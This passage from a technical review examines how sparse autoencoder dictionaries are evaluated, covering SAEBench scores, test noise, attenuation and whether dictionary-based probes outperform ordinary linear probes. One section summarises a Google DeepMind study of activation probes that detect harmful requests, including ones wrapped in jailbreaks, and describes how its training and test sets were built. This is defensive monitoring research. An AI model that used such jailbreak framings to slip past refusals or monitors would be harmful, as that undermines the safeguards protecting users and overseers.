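An ordinary dictionary has to reconstruct the activation only when all its latents are available. A Matryoshka dictionary must also do it with just the first part of its list. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the parts were the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all 65,536. Apart from an extra term that keeps latents from going unused, the training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

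$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048, and the latent for "short" comes later. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input without the "short" latent, so leaving the "starts with S" latent off when the word is "short" would raise the error.

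At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, slightly less than the 72% explained by a BatchTopK dictionary. But its absorption was only 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It typically needed one latent to detect a given first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer to train.

Even the two measures of reconstruction gave different results. At higher L0 values, the Matryoshka dictionary explained less of the variance, but Gemma predicted text about equally well with either dictionary's reconstruction in place.

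Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern across their seven architectures. At L0 values below 100, Matryoshka dictionaries came fifth on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries. At the L0 values researchers normally use, Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight scores (absorption, causal editing, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). Someone who chose by reconstruction would have picked BatchTopK and missed these gains, much as the designers of the interferon trial would have missed a useful drug if they had measured only bacterial killing.

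The lead often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and the Matryoshka dictionaries had no advantage on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

Reconstruction wasn't always misleading. The basic ReLU autoencoder, the oldest design, had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than the other six architectures on absorption, causal editing, SCR and TPP. However, ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of all. Karvonen and colleagues compare the architectures' curves but don't calculate a correlation between reconstruction and the other scores, so their results can't be turned into a trial-level $R^2$.

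### Size, sparsity and training data

Karvonen and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. The table shows the general trend for most architectures. The results for TPP with more latents come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries, which have up to a million latents.

| Score | With more latents | With a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
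| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse | Better |
| SCR | Worse | Often best at moderate values |
| TPP | Worse | Better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Often best at moderate values |

Matryoshka dictionaries were an exception. As they grew, their absorption got only slightly worse and their SCR scores generally improved.

Large dictionaries may have scored poorly because of how they were tested or trained. Removing 20 latents takes away a smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this explained the scores by varying the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, and most architectures still did worse at the larger size. They trained every dictionary on the same amount of text, so each latent in a large dictionary had less to learn from, and their experiment can't rule out that this lowered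 the scores.

No single L0 was best on every test. Scores on TPP and causal editing were highest at L0 values above 400, far outside the usual range, while latents were often easier to interpret at low values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. Lowering L0 to get a better sparsity score may therefore help one use of the dictionary and harm another.

The choice of training data can produce a similar conflict. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on small subsets of activations, some picked at random and others picked to be as varied as possible. Dictionaries trained on the varied subsets had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but worse reconstruction. The varied subsets contained too many unusually large activations, so they represented less of the model's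 normal behavior.

### How noisy are the tests?

These reversals matter only if the other tests measure something real. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's tests, counting sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The simplest check was to score the same dictionary five times, changing only the random choices within the test, such as which texts or latents to sample. The results below are for a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents.

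| Score | Average | Standard deviation over five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 0.04 |

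The last column shows how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be, with one run each, for a researcher to be 95% confident that they really differ. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the gap must be 2.78 times that, or about $3.93\,s$.

For TPP, the gap needed to distinguish a real improvement from luck is larger than the score itself. A published TPP improvement of 0.02 could therefore easily be luck, whereas the same improvement on sae-probes would be well beyond the variation between repeated runs.

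The causal editing score is the average of two scores, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other facts alone. Each of the two had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but when one rose the other tended to fall, so the average barely changed.

### Do the tests track known features?

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin needed dictionaries of known quality, and got them using the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

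The artificial model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are active on up to 40% of activations, others on about 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent can't be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. About 34 features are active at once. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because researchers assume that real models also have more features than any dictionary can represent.

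Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure recovery in two ways. They pair each latent with a different feature to maximise total cosine similarity, then average the similarity across pairs. They also compute an F1 score for how closely each latent's firing matches its feature's activity, counting both misses and false alarms as errors.

Chanin then compared these measures with the SAEBench tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two scores place the dictionaries. For $n$ dictionaries without ties, it is

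$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a dictionary's two ranks. Suppose explained variance ranks four dictionaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a probing test ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. That looks impressive, but two random orderings of four dictionaries agree at least this well one time in six.

Chanin had 35 trained dictionaries, one for each combination of five architectures and seven values of L0. The table gives the rank correlation between the dictionaries' scores on each test and their average similarity to the true features.

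| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing did well. The combinations stand for concepts that a model might represent with several features, such as "the letter L", which could be capital or lowercase. The single-feature test became too easy with 16 latents. Nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also tracked F1 less well, because a probe can learn to ignore a latent's weak false positives.

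TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents were unrelated to feature recovery. They were more closely related to recovery when Chanin tested TPP on rare features that the dictionaries had no room for, where a good test should find nothing. Karvonen and colleagues also found, oddly, that dictionaries for an untrained version of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than dictionaries for the trained model. They warn against reading much into this because probes on an untrained model start from a lower accuracy.

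SCR looks reasonable with 10 latents removed, but 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries beat a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features. With 50 latents removed, the rank correlation between dictionary quality and SCR was −0.31, and with 500 the better dictionaries clearly tended to get lower scores. SAEBench's main results use 20, where the correlation was still positive in a smaller set of 15 dictionaries, but that isn't far from where the sign changes.

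TPP may be a better test than the original result suggests. Chanin also tried three variants of the artificial activations, with rarer features, more common features or more variable strengths. TPP's rank correlation with recovery was between 0.65 and 0.77 on these, compared with 0.18 on the original when calculated the same way. But each variant had only nine dictionaries, and four of those were deliberately broken or perfect, which almost any test should rank correctly. Among the five ordinary dictionaries, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across the variants.

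Tests on artificial features also can't settle which architecture is best. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best despite their poor explained variance, as SAEBench would suggest. They stayed ahead when the family trees were deeper or shallower. But the comparison left out plain TopK dictionaries, which did best when Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark. On their simpler activations, without family trees, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost nothing. The ranking evidently depends on how the features are arranged, and nobody knows how features are arranged in real models.

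### What happens to the scores during training?

A dictionary should do better on a good test as it trains. Chanin scored four dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, at regular checkpoints over 1.5 billion training tokens. Scores on probing, causal editing and automated interpretability improved. But TPP fell for all four dictionaries when 50 or more latents were removed, and SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK dictionaries even when only 10 were removed.

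Chanin treats this as a clear sign that the tests are faulty, but a dictionary could in principle get worse at isolating concepts as it gets better at reconstructing activations, because absorption and good reconstruction both lower the training loss. For SCR with many latents removed, though, a faulty test is the more likely explanation, given the negative correlation with known features.

Chanin also checked whether the tests rank dictionaries in the same order. Across the four dictionaries just described, which differ a lot, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. Chanin then trained four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed only in how many nested parts each training step used. Across those, the average was 0.08, so knowing one score barely helped predict the others. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the same probing test had a rank correlation of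 −0.4.

Both averages are rough because each group has only four dictionaries. But researchers usually face the harder case of comparing similar dictionaries to learn whether a small change to a penalty or an activation function helps. Chanin retrained the four similar dictionaries with three random seeds. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, a different dictionary scored best with each seed. Chance alone would produce this result fairly often for any one score, but it means that someone who trains each design once may be reporting the luckiest run.

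### Reconstruction error is steady, but is it valid?

Reconstruction error was among the steadiest measures in the audit. For the four very different dictionaries, the gaps between average reconstruction errors were about 14 times the size of the random variation between checkpoints. The same ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The four similar Matryoshka dictionaries also ranked in the same order of reconstruction error on all three seeds.

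This helps explain why researchers like reconstruction. A small improvement shows up clearly, while tests closer to real uses might miss it. But giving steadier results doesn't make reconstruction a good substitute for those tests, just as a bathroom scale's steady readings don't make weight a good substitute for a doctor's judgement of someone's health.

Matching pursuit dictionaries show how a steady measure can mislead. They choose active latents one at a time, picking the one that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the process on what is left. On the artificial activations, they had the best explained variance of the five architectures but recovered features poorly.

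Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this to the overlap between feature directions. When they put the features into fewer dimensions, which made their directions overlap more by chance, the other architectures explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more but recovered the features less well. Its flexible encoder could use the chance overlaps to build a close copy of the activation from the wrong latents.

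This comes close to the surrogate paradox. Within an architecture, raising L0 improves reconstruction, and the average similarity to the true features stays level or rises slightly. Switching to matching pursuit also improves reconstruction, but it makes recovery of the true features worse.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. They compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million activations with dictionaries trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with the smaller dataset, but only 2% of the latents had a close match in the fully trained dictionary (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder). With 50 million activations, reconstruction was very close to the full run, but only 29% of the latents matched.

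A latent without a match isn't necessarily bad. Chanin cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which training runs that differed only in random seed shared about 30% of their latents. But the missing matches do mean that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well while giving a researcher mostly different latents to study. Several SAEBench scores also did not rise steadily with more training data, and absorption was often lower in dictionaries trained on less.

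### What is left of SAEBench without SCR and TPP?

If we follow Chanin's advice and ignore SCR and TPP, Matryoshka dictionaries still lead on absorption, causal editing and sparse probing while trailing on reconstruction, so the main reversal holds. The probing lead is the weakest evidence for it, because SAEBench's probing scores fall in a narrow range and the test is fairly noisy. The absorption gap, 0.05 against 0.49, is too large for noise to explain. However, Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, and low absorption is useful only if it helps with some task.

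That leaves causal editing as the best evidence that Matryoshka dictionaries are more useful in practice. The score is steady, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features, because artificial activations don't come from a language model that could be edited. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random ones could match a fully trained dictionary on this test.

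The case against large dictionaries gets much weaker. Most of it came from SCR, TPP and absorption. Chanin's repeated runs include two Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which allow a small comparison:

| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
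| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Causal editing | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The larger dictionary seems to lose more than it gains when SCR is included, but without SCR it is slightly better on causal editing and interpretability, and equal on the most reliable probing test. It does worse on the older probing test, but by slightly less than the smallest reliable difference. The main remaining evidence that larger dictionaries are less useful is absorption, though this comparison covers only one pair of dictionaries, which may also differ in L0.

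The finding that no single L0 suits every purpose still holds. Causal editing and absorption scores improve at high L0, latents are easier to interpret at low L0, and probing is often best in between. Basic ReLU dictionaries also still trail the others on absorption and causal editing as well as reconstruction.

Dropping SCR and TPP has a drawback, because they can detect a badly broken dictionary even if they are poor at ranking working ones. Chanin took a Gemma Scope dictionary and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its activations but was given another latent's direction. Such a dictionary would be useless for steering. Its scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability didn't change, because those tests don't use the directions. But SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and causal editing from 0.697 to 0.290.

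### How noise can make a good proxy look bad

A noisy test can make a strong relationship between a proxy and usefulness look weak, an effect that statisticians call attenuation.

To see how it works, think of each measured score as a true score plus random noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the dictionaries:

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

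If the noise in the proxy is unrelated to the noise in the test, it doesn't make the two scores move together or apart on average. It only makes each of them vary more. A correlation divides the shared movement by the total variation, so it shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{proxy}} \times R_{\text{test}}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.6, the proxy's reliability is 0.9 and the test's reliability is 0.4, the observed correlation is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.36$. The proxy accounts for 36% of the variation in usefulness ($R^2$) but appears to account for only 13%. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but noise weakens rank correlations in much the same way.

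Reliability also depends on how much the true scores of the compared dictionaries vary. If the noise in a test has a variance of 1 and the dictionaries' true scores have a variance of 9, the reliability is 0.9. Among similar dictionaries whose true scores have a variance of only 0.25, the same test has a reliability of 0.2. This is probably part of why Chanin found moderate agreement between tests for very different dictionaries and almost none for similar ones.

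Chanin's results for the four similar Matryoshka dictionaries give a rough sense of scale. Chanin calculated how much of each score's variance came from the dictionary's design rather than the training seed or checkpoint. The share was 0.39 for explained variance, 0.27 for sae-probes with one latent, and 0.05 for the older probing test with one latent.

If we treat these shares as reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between explained variance and sae-probes would produce a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.27} \approx 0.32$. For the older probing test, the correlation would be 0.14. These figures apply to a single checkpoint from a single training run, and averaging over several would raise them. The share for explained variance is also somewhat too low, because some real improvement during training counts as noise.

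Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula is meant to correct for noise, but it works badly when the reliabilities are low. With a square root of 0.14, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.71, while one of 0.20 becomes 1.43, which is impossible for a correlation. The noise in the two scores may also be related. If a lucky training run improves both a dictionary's reconstruction and its probing score, the observed correlation could be too high.

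Attenuation can't explain every bad result, either. Independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it, so it can't account for SCR's correlation of −0.64 with known features. It also doesn't explain why matching pursuit dictionaries recover so little despite reconstructing so well, since both measurements barely changed between training runs.

Better tests would help more than corrections. sae-probes cut the standard deviation between repeated runs from 0.009 to 0.001 by using 113 datasets instead of five and tuning each probe more carefully. A researcher can also train each design with several seeds and average the scores, though this multiplies the compute needed for training.

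## Do better-scoring dictionaries give better probes?

Researchers already use probes to look for things like deception in a model's activations, so probing is a practical test for dictionaries. It also has an obvious baseline, an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations.

A dictionary can't give a probe any information that the activations lack, because the encoder computes every latent from them. The dictionary usually loses some information, since its reconstruction is imperfect. With plenty of labelled examples, an ordinary probe trained on the activations should therefore do at least as well as one trained on the latents.

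Researchers hoped dictionaries would help when examples are scarce or misleading. An ordinary probe has a weight for each of the thousands of entries in an activation. With only 20 examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and some rely on accidental patterns, such as the harmful prompts all being short. If one latent already represents the concept, training only has to select that latent and set a threshold. The probe should then need less data, pick up fewer accidental cues, and keep working on unfamiliar text.

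### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on the 113 yes-or-no datasets that sae-probes now uses. The tasks range from easy ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and three Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Every probe used activations from the last token of the text. The dictionary probes applied logistic regression to 16 or 128 latents, a method called k-sparse probing. The baselines applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

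Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Someone with a new task doesn't know in advance which method will work best, so they try several and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. Kantamneni and colleagues copied this procedure with and without dictionary probes among the options, and measured

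$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(\text{choice with dictionary probes}) - \text{AUC}(\text{choice without them})$$

on separate test data. If the dictionary probe isn't chosen, $\Delta$ is zero. It can also be negative. Suppose a dictionary probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best baseline 0.90, but their test scores are 0.86 and 0.88. Adding the dictionary probe then costs 0.02.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions, where dictionaries were supposed to help, gave these results:

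| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for dictionary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

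For the last two conditions, they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been misleading. The first three results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

The selection procedure may have put dictionaries at a slight disadvantage, because it chose the dictionary probe when methods tied on the validation data, and ties are common with very few examples. But the best dictionary probe also did worse on average than the best baseline in a direct comparison.

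The size of the gap varies a lot between tasks. Here are four of them, with AUC for logistic regression on the last token:

| Task | Raw activations | Dictionary with L0 of 68 | Dictionary with L0 of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Moral judgement | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
| Whether a person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| General common sense | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.708 |

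The failure under covariate shift is the most surprising, since a latent for a concept should detect it in new contexts. One latent detected "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, although its written description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", didn't limit it to English.

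Accidental cues explained little of the failure. A language model ranked the eight latents in each of three probes by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the third task, the probe worked best with all eight latents.

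### Advantages that disappeared

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes in detecting text related to biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

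But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. A further comparison added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to and averages over them, and both kinds of probe could use either one token or all of them. The dictionary probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. This comparison covered at most 60 datasets, so a handful of them account for the whole change.

In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe other early results that didn't hold up. Dictionary probes seemed to outperform other methods on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. With validation data alone, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do best. They also found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, apparently by firing on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full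 stop and the human ones in a space. The dictionary turned out not to be necessary for this discovery, because the ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

Dictionary probes did keep a partial advantage when some labels were wrong. Three language models classified 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset as grammatical or ungrammatical, and their vote differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Over the whole test set, all three had about the same accuracy. The result on mislabelled sentences fits the original hope, because a probe with one latent has limited capacity to learn wrong labels.

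### Detecting harmful requests

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a narrower test with a more direct safety use. They wanted a probe that detects harmful user requests, even those wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. For the 3,850 unfamiliar test examples, they used other collections, two new jailbreaks and two new ways to make harmless prompts look dangerous, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

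An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

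To find out whether the dictionary was losing information, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstruction instead of on selected latents. On familiar test prompts, the AUC was only 0.002 lower than with raw activations, so a test on those prompts alone would have shown almost no loss. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chat. With the original dictionary, the probe therefore misranked about one pair of unfamiliar prompts in 20, compared with about one in a thousand for the ordinary probe.

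The comparison slightly favours the ordinary probe. The team noticed, while inspecting the dictionary, that one of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training, so the ordinary probe benefited from a correction that the dictionary had helped them make.

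The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that the probing result alone would not have been enough, but that other groups had reported failures in unlearning and steering, and that problems such as absorption were accumulating. They kept dictionaries as a tool and thought some work on them was still worthwhile, but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. They planned to compare the internals of related models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. One member wrote in the comments that since the early experiments they had done little work of this kind and had moved to evaluations and other uses of model internals.

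### Where dictionary probes have won

The clearest success for dictionary probes is a commercial system described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). It finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on synthetic messages, but the system had to work on real ones. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and a dictionary with 32,768 latents.

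On real messages, the dictionary probes found more of the personal information than ordinary probes did. This held even against ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the baseline that had eliminated the earlier advantage. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the dictionary probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the dictionary probe.

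Goodfire sells interpretability work and evaluated its own product on one task. The company suggests several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the probes judged single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. In tests on synthetic data, dictionary probes didn't beat ordinary ones on English alone. Goodfire also suggests its smaller dictionary helped, but Kantamneni and colleagues found the number of latents made little difference.

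Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI had a more mixed result on GPT-4o. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, they trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their dictionary had about 512,000 latents, and the dictionary probes used each latent's highest activation in the text. These probes generally beat ordinary ones that read the last token, except on sentiment when there were few examples. But they didn't try an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The dictionary probes also generalised worse than the last-token probe in two of four tests on unfamiliar text.

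Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training an ordinary probe on the model's activations at the end of the text. These probes matched the dictionary probes when there were many examples and usually beat them when there were few. This method requires running the model again for the monitoring question, so they recommend dictionary probes when that would take too much compute.

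### What does losing to an ordinary probe show?

Sam Marks, who has used dictionaries to remove bias from classifiers, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that its experiments test the more general idea that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. In Marks's view, they don't test how well dictionaries break activations into concepts, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one.

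Marks also thinks that when dictionaries lose to a simple method, the task is more to blame than the dictionaries. If an ordinary probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, the task doesn't require understanding the model's internals, so no other interpretability method would be needed either. A fairer test would use what makes latents special, for example by having a person read their descriptions and remove those that a detector shouldn't rely on.

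A member of the DeepMind team replied that dictionaries should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. They would have been content if dictionary probes had come close. To them, a large gap suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because it was poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

Another commenter developed the second possibility, suggesting that the model might have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with the dataset's definition of harm but isn't the same. A good dictionary would find the model's concept and lose some accuracy on the dataset's definition. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request.

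Artificial activations can help separate these explanations, because the concepts to detect are the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. The dictionaries scored lower even though every concept was a true feature, so at least part of the problem lies in the dictionaries. But the probes had a big advantage, because they learned from 2 million labelled activations and the dictionaries had no labels.

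A study of a protein model suggests that the information a probe needs is often in the dictionary but spread over many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares ways to detect the shapes that parts of a protein fold into, such as helices and strands. An ordinary probe had an F1 score of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single latent scored 0.73 and 0.51. But a probe that used all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the model, and about 82% in the part that generates the final structure.

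For someone who only wants a detector, the ordinary probe is the right comparison, and it usually performs better than a probe built on a dictionary. This result is weaker evidence about whether a dictionary is useful for other things, and it doesn't show that ordinary probes are reliable everywhere. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both kinds of probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

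### Which scores predict a good probe?

A researcher cannot tell from any of this which of two dictionaries will make the better probe. There is less evidence on that question, and most of it concerns L0.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer and found that a higher L0 generally gave better probes. In all four tasks in the table above, the dictionary with an L0 of 408 beat the one with an L0 of 68. Dictionaries with more latents did very slightly worse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) also report that a dictionary with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse at detecting spam than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408. These two dictionaries differ in both size and sparsity, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

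Raising L0 improves probing only up to a point. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained BatchTopK dictionaries with a wide range of L0s on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested them on the same collection of probing tasks. Probing performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. With JumpReLU dictionaries, it declined much less at high L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so by this test they are too sparse.

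Their explanation is that a dictionary with too few active latents has to use each one to represent several features. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed features that tended to occur together into the same latents. Its reconstruction error was still only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary that contained the true features and was also limited to five latents at a time. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error at the same sparsity would therefore have favored the dictionary with mixed features over the one with the true features.

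Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose another score for choosing L0, the average overlap between pairs of latent directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $N$ is the number of pairs. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the score should rise when L0 is wrong. With artificial activations, it was lowest at the true L0. In the real models, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, which is also where probing began to get worse. It was less informative at high L0 values, and they recommend using it mainly to rule out dictionaries that are far too sparse. Unlike most proxies, this one has at least had a check against probe accuracy, but only on a few layers of two small models.

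The main evidence on reconstruction comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight kinds of dictionary published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally had better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Probe accuracy also rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation around it. Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may not be a good proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

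Probing can also improve a lot while reconstruction and interpretability scores barely change. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) introduces an encoder based on the cosine similarity between an activation and each latent's direction. On Qwen3-8B, two versions of it matched an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on reconstruction. They scored 19.2% and 21.3% on an automated interpretability test, compared with 20.1% for the ordinary dictionary. But single-latent accuracy on SAEBench's probing tasks rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. The probing test is fairly noisy, but the gain is several times larger than noise could explain, and it held across three training runs.

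The interpretability score can also fall while probe accuracy rises. When the DeepMind team trained dictionaries further on chat data, they sometimes first reset a share of the latents so that these could learn new concepts. The reset could lower the average interpretability score compared with the chat dictionaries they had already released, but it still improved the probes, possibly because the average includes thousands of latents unrelated to harmful requests.

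The team also warns that a plain average can hide bad latents. A dictionary could score well with many easily described latents that almost never fire and a few incomprehensible ones that do most of the reconstruction. When the team gave more weight to latents that fire often, most kinds of dictionary became less interpretable as L0 rose. On the same layer of the base version of that model, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes got better as L0 rose. Choosing the most interpretable dictionary would therefore tend to give worse probes, at least within that range of L0.

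Pooling dictionaries with different L0 is also risky when testing reconstruction as a surrogate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising L0 from 50 to 200 improves explained variance from 0.70 to 0.80 and probe accuracy from 0.82 to 0.84. A new design adds 0.03 to explained variance at both settings but doesn't change accuracy. Across these four dictionaries, explained variance and accuracy have a correlation of 0.96, even though the new design's better reconstruction doesn't improve probing. The comparison therefore has to hold L0 fixed, as well as the language model.

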